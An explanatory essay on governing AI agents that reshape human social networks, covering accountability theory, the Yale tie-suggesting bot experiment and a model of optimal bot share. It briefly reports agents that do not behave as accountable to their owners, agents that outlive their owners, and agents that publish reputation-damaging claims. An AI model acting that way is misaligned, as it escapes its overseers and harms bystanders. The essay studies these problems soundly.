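# Governing AI agents that intervene in human social networks without central oversight

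## What it means for an AI agent to intervene in a social network

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Some AI agents act on human relationships by suggesting that two people meet, writing to strangers on their owner's behalf, opening profiles on social sites, or publishing claims that damage somebody's reputation. Governing these agents means deciding who may deploy them, who can monitor what they do, and who is accountable when something goes wrong. This is difficult mostly because the agents have many owners, and often no single body can see all of them or order them to stop.

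The word "agent" covers a wide range of systems. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert's summary of an Oxford symposium in the summer of 2025, describes a spectrum with thermostats near one end and self-driving cars near the other. It uses four measures from the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: how independently a system acts, how many and how large its effects are, how complicated its goals are, and how wide a range of tasks it handles. A system can score low on one measure and high on another. For example, a bot, meaning an agent that follows simple fixed rules, scores low on complexity but may still affect a great many people. The symposium's participants also saw a trade-off between autonomy and human control, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from its autonomy, and a strict rule that a human must approve each step often defeats the purpose of having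 an agent.

Any such agent involves several parties. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and gives it instructions. The model provider supplies the AI model it runs on. The platform is the service where it interacts with people, such as a forum, a dating site or a code-sharing site.

### One introduction among five people

Ana, Ben and Carla all know one another. Carla also knows Dev, and Dev knows Eva. Social scientists call this a social network, meaning a set of people and the ties, or connections, between pairs of them.

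The simplest measure of a person's position is their number of ties, which network researchers call degree. Carla has three and Eva has one. Clustering is the share of pairs among a person's contacts who know each other. Someone with *k* contacts has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of contacts. Carla's three contacts form three pairs (Ana and Ben, Ana and Dev, Ben and Dev), and only Ana and Ben know each other, so her clustering is 1/3.

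Now an agent introduces Ben to Dev, and they get on.

| Person | Ties before | Ties after | Clustering before | Clustering after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Carla | 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Dev | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Eva | 1 | 1 | undefined (one contact) | undefined (one contact) |

Only Ben and Dev took part in the introduction. Carla still has her three ties, but her clustering has doubled. Before the introduction, Ana and Ben could reach Dev and Eva only through her. Now none of those four pairs needs her, a loss that neither measure captures directly. If she used to get favours for passing on job leads, those favours may stop. Eva may never hear of the introduction, but she is now two steps from Ben instead of three, so a rumour that starts with him has a shorter path to her. Ana's numbers stay the same, but she has gained a second route to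 Dev.

These changes may not harm Carla, and she may even welcome them. But Ben and Dev's agreement does not cover everyone whose position changed. For the purposes of governance, Carla is an affected person because an agent changed her position in the network, whether or not she uses the agent herself.

### Introductions, contacts for an owner, and attacks on standing

A network intervention is an action intended to change people's ties or standing in a network, or to use those ties or that standing to change their behaviour. Three kinds are common, and they differ in who has a chance to refuse.

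An agent can propose ties between other people, as with Ben and Dev. Researchers at Yale had simple bots make such suggestions. An agent can also propose cutting a tie. Ben and Dev can each decline, which protects them but not Carla.

An agent can also create ties for its owner by writing to strangers, accepting invitations or opening a dating profile. The owner has presumably agreed to this in general, but perhaps not to the particular profile or message. The stranger has no say until the message arrives, and may answer it thinking a person wrote it.

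Other agents change a person's standing, or how the rest of a community regards them. Suppose an agent publishes an article that accuses Carla of dishonesty. The article doesn't itself change any ties, but Ana may cut her tie to Carla if she believes it. Carla has no chance to decline, and because the damage reaches her through other people's decisions, it is harder to say how much of it the agent caused.

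The same agent may do all three in an afternoon, so it makes more sense to sort actions this way than to sort products.

### Two meanings of "without central oversight"

People use "decentralised" for two situations, each of which can occur without the other. Sometimes they mean that an agent has only local information, which covers a person, that person's contacts and maybe the contacts' contacts, but not the whole network. At other times they mean that no body has authority over all the agents in the network.

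Central oversight in the full sense requires one body that can see all the agents acting in a network and has the authority to stop them. It doesn't depend on how much data each agent has about the network. Suppose a company runs a thousand bots on its own site and gives each bot data on only the ten people nearest to it. The company can still switch off all thousand at once. Now suppose three rival firms have each copied the full list of who follows whom on a public site, and each runs an agent that uses the list to plan introductions. Nobody can stop all three agents, except perhaps the site, and only if it can tell which accounts are theirs.

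The two conditions affect each other. An operator whose agent has only local data cannot easily know what an introduction does to someone like Eva, and if no organization oversees the agents, perhaps nobody else knows either.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an extreme case of missing authority, in which an agent earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. When the agent then causes harm, there is no owner to contact.

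### Who has to answer

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. This definition is narrower than the word's frequent use as general praise for good institutions, and it can be checked against a case. The actor has a duty to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but still gets results. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information.

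This definition excludes several things that people call accountability. A public log of an agent's actions provides transparency, but it becomes part of accountability only when a particular forum can use it to question someone. An off switch provides control, but pressing it doesn't oblige anyone to explain what the agent did. Asking Ben and Dev for permission beforehand is consultation, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct.

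Bovens found it hard to identify the actor even in the institutions of the European Union. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, had called this the problem of many hands, in which many officials contribute in different ways to a decision and it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for it to any of them. AI agents add more contributors. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists what can feed into a single action, including the standing instructions, the user's request, the model's generated text, the results of tool calls, and the behaviour of other agents. It is also hard to assign responsibility to the owner alone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owner, and that responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers once agents trigger one another's actions.

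Bovens sets out four ways an accountability forum can assign responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. It can hold the organisation responsible as a body, call the person at the top to account, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each individual by what he or she contributed. He wrote these for large public organisations, and they transfer badly to a crowd of agents with unrelated operators, because the crowd has no corporate body, no one is at the top, and the operators never joined a common organisation. That leaves judging each operator individually, which is the fairest of the four methods but demands the most evidence.

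### The responsibility gap

In the many-hands problem, responsible people exist but are hard to identify. Matthias made a more radical claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is that when a machine learns, there may be no responsible person. He argued that responsibility follows control. A manufacturer specifies how a device behaves, and the operating manual passes control to the operator, who then answers for normal use. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

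A learning machine breaks this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The lift had adjusted its own settings to the traffic in the building, so the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do that day, and no operator chose it. Matthias concluded that in such cases nobody has enough control to take responsibility. Society can either give up the machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility. His argument relied on machines that change while in use, but the worry also applies to any agent whose particular actions its makers and operators cannot predict.

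*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, usefully separates three problems in assigning responsibility. The first is working out how much responsibility each person bears when several are at fault, as when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died. The second is identifying the person to blame, as when someone drops chewing gum on the pavement and nobody can find out who did it. The third is a responsibility gap, where there is no such person to find. An anonymous operator who never comes forward is an example of the second problem, so tracing would help, but it would not resolve a responsibility gap.

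The chapter then argues that lack of control does not create a gap in responsibility. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist had no control at that moment. Most people would still hold the driver responsible, because the driver knew of the risk and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, someone who deploys an autonomous system is responsible for the kinds of accident it foreseeably causes, even if nobody could foresee the particular one. The chapter admits that there may be a gap where the consequences really are unforeseeable.

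It is not obvious how much that limit matters for networks. An operator with local data could hardly predict that Carla would lose her place as go-between, but a sketch of a five-person network is enough to show that introductions affect outsiders. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) offers a sensible standard for holding executives responsible when they plead ignorance. They need not have foreseen the specific act, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. Operators could foresee harms in the same way, at least the more common ones.

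Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and finds too many responsible people where Matthias found none. He starts from a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own but still owes the family an explanation and some acknowledgement of his part. Kiener holds that a person owes this when they caused the harm and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type. A partial contribution is enough, so engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have to answer for one crash.

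That gives an affected person more people to ask for an answer, though each may owe them less. The answer Kiener requires can be as short as an assurance that the driver did his best, and it need not carry the kind of consequences Bovens requires (legal liability has its own tests). The condition also depends on a prior obligation. Drivers plainly have a duty to avoid pedestrians, but it is much less settled whether someone who runs an introduction agent has a duty to the friends of the people it introduces.

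### Assigning duties in advance

If responsibility depends on earlier duties, one remedy is to create those duties before anything goes wrong. Thompson proposes this for organisations and calls it "prospective design responsibility". Investigators study past failures, and then the organisation appoints specific people as overseers, who must monitor its structure and change it or recommend changes. At the next failure, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many people contributed. The overseers must be independent and well informed, but Thompson concedes that these requirements conflict, since people tend to learn how an organisation works by getting close to those inside it.

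I find this the most practical of the replies to the gap, but it needs someone with the power to appoint the overseer.

A company can name an overseer for its own bots. On a site where hundreds of strangers run agents, perhaps only the platform could name one, and no single platform can oversee an agent that works across several.

Leibo and colleagues would attach duties to the agent itself when it has no traceable owner. Their model is the maritime practice of arresting a ship. Shipowners are often distant or hidden behind shell companies, so the law lets a claimant sue the vessel, and a court can have it sold to pay the claim. Similarly, if an agent had a stable identity and its own money, a court could seize its funds or halt its software. That works only if there are funds to seize or a copy to halt. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), give a reason for caution about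 the whole approach. They argue that agency is something people attribute to a thing, and that companies may gain from the attribution because it moves blame from the firm to the software.

Some writers doubt that the duties can secure accountability, or that they need to. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) claims to prove that accountability is impossible in groups of humans and agents under formally specified conditions. The result applies to a real network only if those conditions hold there. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome. The Cambridge chapter adds that a programmer who repairs a faulty system may prevent the next accident even if no one is a candidate for punishment. This seems too relaxed for attacks on a person's standing, because repairing the agent does not restore Carla's reputation.

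### Five questions for every case

The disputes about gaps depend on facts that differ between incidents: what the operator asked for, what anyone could have known, and whether somebody already had a duty to act. Five questions help identify those facts.

1. Who set the goal? An operator may have asked for a particular introduction, or only told the agent to "help people make friends" and left the means to the software.
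2. Who could see the agent's actions, either as they happened or in a record afterwards? Seeing one agent is different from seeing all the agents that act on the same people.
3. Did the affected people agree? Ben and Dev may have done so. Nobody asked Carla or Eva.
4. Who could stop the agent, and did they know in time that there was something to stop?
5. Who answered afterwards, to which forum, and what consequences could that forum bring about?

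## The Yale experiment with bots that suggest ties

The five questions are easiest to answer when somebody has recorded every tie and choice. Shirado and Christakis had such a record for *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020) because they built the network themselves. They ran an online game among 1,024 people and added bots that suggested which ties players should make or break. When the bots helped people leave uncooperative partners, the share of players who cooperated rose from 60% to 79%. When the bots introduced people to cooperative partners instead, that share fell from 70% to 32%.

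Shirado and Christakis explained in *Interdisciplinary Case Study* (2020), a short account of the project, that a person without something like a boss's power finds it very hard to make a group cooperate. They wanted to know whether bots with equally little power could do it by acting only on the ties around them.

### The game

The experiment ran from August to November 2018. The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks, and they played anonymously in 64 groups of 16. The software connected about 30% of the possible pairs in each group at random, which gave a player 4.4 human neighbours on average. (A neighbour here is anyone to whom the player has a tie.)

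Each player started with $1.00 and played 30 rounds without knowing how many there would be. In every round a player could cooperate, which cost $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10, or defect, which cost nothing and gave nothing. The choice applied to all neighbours at once. Players received a bonus based on their earnings, $9.50 on average, plus $3.00 for completing the tutorial and the game.

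Suppose a player has *k* neighbours and *c* of them cooperate. Her earnings for the round, in dollars, are

- 0.10*c* − 0.05*k* if she cooperates
- 0.10*c* if she defects.

A player always earns 0.05*k* more in that round by defecting than by cooperating. But each player earns 0.05*k* if everyone cooperates and nothing if everyone defects. A cooperator makes money only when more than half of her neighbours cooperate.

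After each round, the players saw what their neighbours had done. The software then picked 5% of all pairs, six on average, and randomly chose one member of each pair to decide whether to change their connection. That person could cut the tie if there was one, or create one if there wasn't, without the other's agreement. Before deciding, they could see whether the other person had just cooperated.

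### Random, engaged and disengaged offers

In the first experiment, each group with bots had 16, one attached to each person. The tie-suggesting bots always cooperated and offered their person an extra chance to rewire, which the person could ignore. These offers raised the share of ties open to change in a round from 5% to 16%, so about two-thirds of the opportunities came from bots. Shirado and Christakis then varied how the bots chose the other person in the tie.

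Under the random rule, a bot suggested making or breaking a tie with a randomly chosen person. Under the engaged rule, it suggested a new tie with somebody who had just cooperated. The researchers hoped that defectors who met cooperators this way might start cooperating too. Under the disengaged rule, the bot suggested cutting an existing tie with somebody who had just defected.

Three control conditions had no such offers. One had no bots. In another, the bots simply cooperated, and in the third they played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying their neighbour's last move. The two conditions with bots tested whether the ten cents a cooperating bot gives its neighbour each round changed behaviour by itself. Cooperation declined with both kinds of bot much as it did without bots.

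| Bots' offers | Cooperating in first round | Cooperating in last round | Estimated change in a player's odds of cooperating, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% | −13.5% |
| Random | 67.2% | 68.1% | −4.3% |
| Engaged | 69.9% | 31.7% | −11.7% |
| Disengaged | 60.4% | 79.4% | +8.7% |

Odds here are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting. The last column converts the slopes from the study's regression, which uses every choice in every round.

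The engaged and disengaged groups had the same number of bots, and their players were equally free to reject the bots' suggestions, yet the groups ended 48 percentage points apart. Someone reviewing the two designs in advance might well have preferred the engaged rule, because introducing people sounds kinder than separating them.

Whether the engaged bots did harm depends on the comparison. Random offers kept cooperation roughly level, so choosing engaged offers instead was clearly harmful. The evidence of harm is weaker when the comparison is with groups that had no bots. The engaged groups finished about five points lower than those groups, but they also started about five points higher, and their estimated rate of decline in the regression was slightly slower.

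### What one cut tie does

The software gave players labels such as "j2" and "y9". Suppose j2 cooperates and has five neighbours, three of whom cooperate. She pays $0.25, receives $0.30 and nets $0.05 a round. Her bot offers to cut her tie to y9, who has just defected, and she accepts. With four neighbours left, she pays $0.20 a round, still receives $0.30 and nets $0.10.

Her income has doubled, and y9 has lost the $0.10 a round that she used to give him. Together they are $0.05 a round worse off. A cut therefore makes the group richer only if it changes how people behave afterwards.

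The study's regression suggests how it could. Players were less likely to cooperate when they had many neighbours, and more likely to when many of their neighbours cooperated. After losing y9, j2 has fewer neighbours but just as many cooperating ones, so she pays less and is less tempted to defect.

Now suppose y9 was never among j2's five neighbours, and an engaged bot offers him a tie to her. He accepts, and she cannot refuse. She now pays six neighbours while still only three pay her, so she nets nothing, and he gains $0.10 a round. Gaining a cooperating neighbour should encourage him to cooperate, but having more neighbours should discourage him, and in the estimates the two effects nearly cancel. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* (Zhu, 2026), a later study from the same Yale laboratory, attributes the engaged rule's failure to a new defector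 typically hurting the cooperator more than the cooperator helps the defector.

j2 could not refuse the tie, but players could in an earlier game that Zhu reanalysed, where a new tie needed both people's agreement. Among its 1,462 players, defectors accepted between 84% and 90% of offers to connect to a cooperator, depending on how quickly they made decisions in the game. Cooperators who decided quickly accepted only 18.6% of offers to connect to a defector. This suggests that a consent gate, which makes an agent wait for everyone concerned to agree before it creates a tie, would have blocked most of the ties that made the engaged rule so harmful. The gate still needs to be tested, because the earlier game lasted only ten rounds and offered far more chances to rewire.

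A consent gate does nothing for y9 under the disengaged rule, though. Nobody would design a network in which people need permission to leave.

### A single bot with a mixed rule

In a second experiment, with eight more groups, Shirado and Christakis used one bot with five ties instead of sixteen bots with one tie each. It cooperated in every round and followed a fixed procedure for each person connected to it:

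1. If the person defected in the last round, the bot drops its own tie to that person and connects to a randomly chosen cooperator.
2. If the person cooperated but has a neighbour who defected, the bot offers the chance to cut that tie. If several neighbours defected, it picks one at random.
3. If the person and all of the person's neighbours cooperated, the bot offers a new tie to another cooperator.

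j2 has two defecting neighbours, so the bot would begin at step 2 and offer to cut her tie to one of them. If she eventually loses both ties and nobody else defects, the bot moves to step 3 and starts introducing her to new people. A new tie between two cooperators earns each of them $0.05 a round.

The groups with this single bot cooperated significantly more than the groups without bots. As the game went on, the bot had fewer defectors to deal with, and introductions came to make up more than half of its actions. It also drifted to the edge of the network, and people kept up the cooperation largely by themselves. (Fu, Chen and Christakis later modelled how many agents a network can take.)

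Shirado and Christakis find it remarkable that introductions worked here after failing in the first experiment, and they credit the bot's ability to adapt. They are probably right, but the introductions also differed. The engaged bots introduced defectors to cooperators, whereas the single bot made introductions only for someone who had cooperated and whose neighbours had all cooperated, so it never gave a defector a new person to exploit.

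It is also hard to tell which part of the procedure produced the effect. The bot itself punished defectors by withdrawing its ten cents, and the experiment had no comparison group with a single cooperating bot that made no offers.

### How far the result carries

Each condition had only eight groups. Players in a group react to one another, so the effective sample size is closer to eight than to the 128 players. The starting rates also differed by chance, and the disengaged groups began lowest, at 60.4% against an average of 68.2%. Some of their improvement could be a return toward the average. But that would explain fewer than 8 of the 19 points, and their final rate was higher than any condition's starting rate, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

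The setting is a bigger limitation. The players were anonymous and knew only each other's past behavior in the game and number of ties. Someone on a real site may value a friend for reasons unrelated to cooperation. Shirado and Christakis also list several things they did not test, including larger or smaller groups, other payoffs, and bots with inaccurate information.

The method may also need many cooperators at the start. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated pairs of software agents that learned by trial and error whether to cooperate and whether to stay connected. When both agents learned from scratch, cooperation did not emerge, even if they could cut ties at every step. Cooperation did emerge when one agent always cooperated and both could rewire at every step. Cutting off defectors thus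 reinforced existing cooperation but could not create it alone. In the Yale experiment, about two-thirds of players cooperated in the first round, which gave the bots a lot of cooperation to reinforce. The bots might not have the same effect in a forum where most people already behave badly.

No one seems to have directly replicated the Yale bot experiment with human players. The closest version with language models is a small workshop study, *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025). It kept the $0.05 and $0.10 payoffs but had eight language-model agents play 16 rounds, with no people and no tie-suggesting bots. In groups that mixed models, Mistral cooperated in 94% to 100% of its choices, depending on the network, and Phi3 in only 28% to 37%. Cooperation also depended on the prompt. It was 65% with a neutral prompt, 93% when agents were told to maximise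 society's wealth and, oddly, 89% when they were told to maximise their own.

These agents took the place of the players, so we can't tell from the study how well a language model would do as the bot that suggests ties. But the results suggest that an operator who replaced the fixed rule with a language model would have to test each model and each set of instructions separately.

### Telling people about the bots

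Players in the main conditions did not know that some neighbours were bots or that bots had made some of the offers. Shirado and Christakis ran one extra condition, also with eight groups, in which players knew that the game contained bots, which neighbours were bots, and which offers came from them. The bots in this condition used the disengaged rule and remained effective.

That is evidence against any operator's claim that such bots must stay hidden to work. But with eight groups on each side, the comparison could easily miss a moderate drop in the bots' effect. The players learned where an offer came from, but the paper does not list the rule behind it as disclosed.

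Nobody tested disclosure with the engaged rule, and there is reason to doubt it would have helped. Disclosure protects the person who receives an offer and can turn it down. Under the engaged rule, y9 received the offer and had good reason to accept it, whoever made it. The harm fell on j2, who had no decision to make.

Research on other games is mixed on whether an AI label changes how people behave. In two-person games, people tend to cooperate less with an AI partner than with a human one, which some researchers call the machine penalty. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, looked for the same effect in groups of three people and one bot. Across 236 participants, labelling the bot as AI instead of human changed contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100. But players saw only the group's total, so they could not have singled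 out the bot, whereas players in the Yale game saw what each neighbour did.

Labels did matter when people could choose their partners. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points, and any two could close a deal. All the players were human, but the screen presented some of them as AI. In mixed groups, the players labeled as AI earned about 18% less per round. They were left out of agreements more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. Telling players that the AI was acting for a human made no clear difference.

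A bot that suggests ties and has nothing to gain from them may therefore lose little by disclosing that it is a bot. But an agent that negotiates for its owner could cost the owner money by disclosing this, so operators of such agents have a motive to conceal it.

### Voluntary choice and the people left out

Shirado and Christakis call cutting ties to defectors "a form of decentralized ostracism". Players made each cut themselves. No authority expelled anyone, and the bots did not pool their information or enforce a rule.

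There is a good case that this makes it acceptable. People in the groups without bots could cut ties too, and j2 does not owe y9 ten cents a round. Defectors could also start cooperating, and the fall in defection from 40% of players to 21% suggests that many did. The disengaged groups lost ties in the early rounds but had about as many as the groups without bots by the end.

Players were equally free to accept or reject each offer under every rule, yet cooperation still ranged from 32% to 79%. The researchers chose the rule that determined which offers appeared, without input from the players. Accepting a series of sensible suggestions does not mean agreeing to their combined effect.

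y9's position is worse, because he did not get an offer he could decline. He loses income when another player makes a decision at a bot's prompting. Under the game's rules, a player with no neighbours had no choice to make that round, so he could not show that he was now willing to cooperate. In the first experiment, the bot attached to each person should have prevented this. The single bot in the second experiment did not protect against it, and it dropped defectors itself.

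Some people defect because their neighbours do, not to freeload, and would gladly cooperate among cooperators. The disengaged rule isolates them from the community in which they would behave well, which Zhu calls a "problem of segregation". Zhu's data suggest that some defectors are close to changing. A defector who took about 2.7 times as long to decide had 44% higher odds of cooperating in the next round. The Yale bots used only the last choice, so they treated hesitant and determined defectors alike.

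Zhu suggests an intervention that people can understand, which would use decision time to find promising introductions between defectors and cooperators. A planner that another team trained by machine learning also made such introductions, mostly in early rounds. Zhu's approach could spare some people from exclusion, but it would mean judging them by a signal they may not know they are giving, and could fake if they did.

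Part of the problem is that the cooperation rate was the main measure of success, and a group can score well on it while a few members do badly. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, a simulation by de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), tries to measure autonomy and fairness as well. A language model chose persuasive messages for 80 simulated agents, and the version without restrictions produced the most cooperation and the lowest autonomy score. That trade-off is weak evidence about people, because the autonomy score is a formula that falls as exposure to the messages rises. Scoring fairness separately is still a good idea, and a simple way to do it in the Yale game would be to report the earnings and ties of the worst-off players alongside the group's average.

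Defections were recorded in the game, but outside the laboratory someone would also have to decide who counts as a defector. Shirado and Christakis suggest that similar bots might reduce online harassment or help groups that edit material together. In those settings, however, a person who disagrees a lot can look uncooperative. They also warn that bots that create tightly knit clusters might increase groupthink and echo chambers. A bot that offers to disconnect people from whoever annoys them would create an echo chamber fairly directly.

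### Who could see, stop and answer

The researchers set the goal of more cooperation and wrote the bots' rules themselves. The bots did exactly what their code specified, so this case has no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. The human response was hard to predict. An auditor who read the engaged rule line by line would have found nothing wrong with it, so an audit of tie-suggesting bots has to measure what happens to the group.

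The bots worked from local information, but the experiment had full central oversight. One team controlled the software, recorded every move and could have ended any session, while players saw only their own part of the network. Shirado and Christakis published the data and code, so outsiders could check the results afterwards. Each session also ended after about 24 minutes whatever happened, a safeguard that a real social network lacks.

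Every player consented to take part in the study, but that consent did not cover the choice of rule or, except in the extra condition, the presence of bots. A player who received an offer to create or remove a tie could decline it, but the person at the other end of the tie could not refuse the change.

A Yale University committee on research with human subjects approved the study. This was oversight by someone other than the operator, but it came before the study began, so it was not accountability in Bovens's sense. The main forum for that kind of accountability was other scientists, who could question the published results and damage the researchers' reputations if they found fault.

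Such committees also have a narrow task. Under the US federal criteria for approval, published in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), a committee weighs the risks and benefits of the research itself and should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the findings among the risks. Foundations and companies funded the Yale study, so these criteria may not have bound it legally, but they show how the work is usually divided. A committee considers whether half an hour of this game could hurt the players and leaves to others what a dating site might later do with the disengaged rule.

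In the game, the people who lost ties were themselves research subjects, so the ethics committee was responsible for protecting them. On a real site, many of them would be bystanders like Carla. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, a document from a US government advisory committee, finds that the federal rules barely address harm to people outside a study, although ethics committees regularly consider it. A company that used the published code on its own users, without calling it research, would probably not have to ask an ethics committee.

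## A model of how many agents a network can take

The Yale groups never had more than one bot per person, and a single team ran all the bots. On a site that lets anyone run an agent, the number of bots depends on many operators who may not know about one another. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, asked what share of bots would best promote cooperation. They used a mathematical model and computer simulations, with no human players. In the model, cooperation rises to a peak as the share of bots grows and then falls, which they call a "Goldilocks" effect.

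If that is right, nobody can judge a bot without knowing how many others are already on the network. An operator can count its own bots but may not be able to count anyone else's.

These bots also work differently from the ones at Yale. They occupy places in the network and change what their neighbours earn, but they never suggest making or cutting a tie.

### People who copy their neighbours

The main example has 800 places, each tied to four others. Bots fill a share *p* of the places, chosen at random, and people fill the rest.

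People play a donation game with the same structure as the Yale game. Cooperating costs a player *c* per neighbour and gives each neighbour *b*. In the Yale game, *c* was $0.05 and *b* was $0.10.

At each step, the simulation picks one person, who copies the behaviour of one of her human neighbours. She is slightly more likely to copy a neighbour who earns more. Very rarely, she chooses at random instead. The bots never change, and in the basic version nobody copies them.

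Long-run cooperation is the average share of people who cooperate over a very long time. Because random choices are so rare, the formulas treat the network as almost always in one of two states, with everybody cooperating or everybody defecting. Long-run cooperation of 78% therefore means that everybody cooperates about 78% of the time, not that 78% of people cooperate on a given day.

Fu and colleagues compare two kinds of bot. A neutral bot gives its neighbours nothing and takes nothing from them. A tit-for-tat-like bot cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, so a cooperating neighbour gains *b* − *c* from it and a defecting neighbour gains nothing.

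### The minimum share

Without bots, long-run cooperation exceeds one half only if *b*/*c* is larger than *k*, the number of neighbours. In the main example *k* is 4 and *c*/*b* is 2/7, so *b*/*c* is 3.5 and cooperation just misses, at 42%. The minimum share of bots that brings it up to one half is

- ((*c*/*b*)*k* − 1) / (*k* − 1) for tit-for-tat-like bots
- ((*c*/*b*)*k* − 1) / ((*c*/*b*)(*k* − 1)) for neutral bots.

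Both formulas have the same numerator, which here is 8/7 − 1, or 1/7. Dividing it by 3 gives 1/21, or about 4.8%, for tit-for-tat-like bots, and dividing it by 6/7 gives 1/6, or about 16.7%, for neutral bots. In a network of 800, that is roughly 38 tit-for-tat-like bots or 133 neutral ones.

An empty seat helps by reducing the number of people each person deals with. Any human neighbour of yours is connected to you and three other places. If bots fill a sixth of the places, people hold 2.5 of those three on average, so she has an average of 3.5 human neighbours, which is exactly *b*/*c*. Tit-for-tat-like bots reduce human contact in the same way and also reward cooperation, so fewer of them are needed.

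The formulas are consistent with the fall in cooperation in the two Yale control conditions that had bots. A bot that cooperates with everyone benefits defectors as much as it benefits cooperators, and under the formulas no share of such bots lifts cooperation above one half. For tit-for-tat bots at the Yale payoffs, the minimum share is about 39% of a player's neighbours, but in the experiment the share was less than a fifth. The comparison is only rough, because the Yale players could also change their ties.

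### Why more bots stop helping

Fu and colleagues give long-run cooperation, λ, as

λ = 1/2 + [β*N* / 8(*k* − 1)] × *C* × *F*

where *N* is the number of places and β measures how strongly earnings affect whom people copy. *F* is the net advantage of cooperating once the bots have had their effect. With tit-for-tat-like bots in the main example, it grows until bots fill about 69% of the places. The peak comes much earlier because *C* falls the whole way.

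*C* measures how much choice people have about whom to copy. For a person with *m* human neighbours it is 1 − 1/*m*, and the formula averages this over everyone who has at least one. Someone with four human neighbours can compare four sets of earnings and scores 3/4, while someone with only one copies that neighbour regardless of earnings and scores zero. The bots may offer large rewards for cooperation, but these can't help it spread if people have no choice about whom to copy. Cooperation and defection are then equally likely to take over, so λ returns to one half.

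The following values come from putting the paper's settings (β = 0.002, *N* = 800) into its formulas.

| Share of bots | Cooperation, tit-for-tat-like bots | Cooperation, neutral bots | Average human neighbours | People with no human neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% | 4.0 | 0% |
| 20% | 69% | 51% | 3.2 | 0.2% |
| 41% | 78% | 55% | 2.4 | 3% |
| 58% | 74% | 55% | 1.7 | 11% |
| 82% | 60% | 52% | 0.7 | 45% |

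Tit-for-tat-like bots work best when they make up about 41% of the network. Neutral bots work best at about 48%, but cooperation then reaches only 56%. The last two rows are less reliable because the simulations depart from the formulas once bots outnumber people.

The last column shows a loss that the cooperation rate does not capture. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) presents a separate model in which the best share of bots is also intermediate. Bots take up limited room for interaction, so people deal with each other less and the most they can earn falls. The paper calls this loss "crowding out".

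### Two operators in one network

Fu and colleagues treat all the bots as one deployment. The two-operator case is an inference from their formulas that they do not draw themselves.

Suppose an operator fills 41% of the places in this network, the best share for a single operator, with tit-for-tat-like bots. An auditor confirms that cooperation rises from 42% to 78%. A second operator makes the same calculation, and its auditor also tests the bots on a copy of the network with no other bots in it. Both operators pass the audit and deploy their bots.

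The result depends on whether the second operator's bots displace people. If the number of places is fixed, bots now fill 82% of them and cooperation drops to about 60%. If the second operator adds its bots without displacing anyone, bots make up 58% of the network (82 for every 59 people) and cooperation is about 74%.

Both figures are still above the starting level of 42%, so the overshoot loses only some of the gain in cooperation. It harms human contact more seriously, at least when places are fixed, because it leaves 45% of people with no human neighbour.

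Separate audits can also err in the other direction. If two operators each fill 3% of the places, each looks ineffective alone, because 3% is below the minimum share. Together they reach 6%, which is enough.

Testing the second operator's bots in the live network would have revealed the overshoot, but the tester would need access to a network containing everyone's bots. Responsibility for the drop is also unclear. Withdrawing either operator's bots would reverse it, and each operator can truthfully say that its own bots help when they are alone. Bovens's method of judging each contributor individually doesn't settle who is responsible, because the two contributions are identical.

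### Which assumptions matter

The minimum shares and the location of the peak do not depend on β, but the height of the peak does. The formulas hold only for weak selection, meaning that earnings barely influence whom people copy. Doubling β would put the peak at about 107%, which is impossible. The 78% peak is therefore only illustrative and does not forecast results for any real site.

The formulas also assume that everyone has the same number of neighbours and that bots are placed at random, whereas real operators would probably target well-connected people. Fu and colleagues ran further simulations on uneven networks, with simulated people and agents based on language models, sometimes putting the agents in the best-connected positions. They again found a minimum share and a best share of agents.

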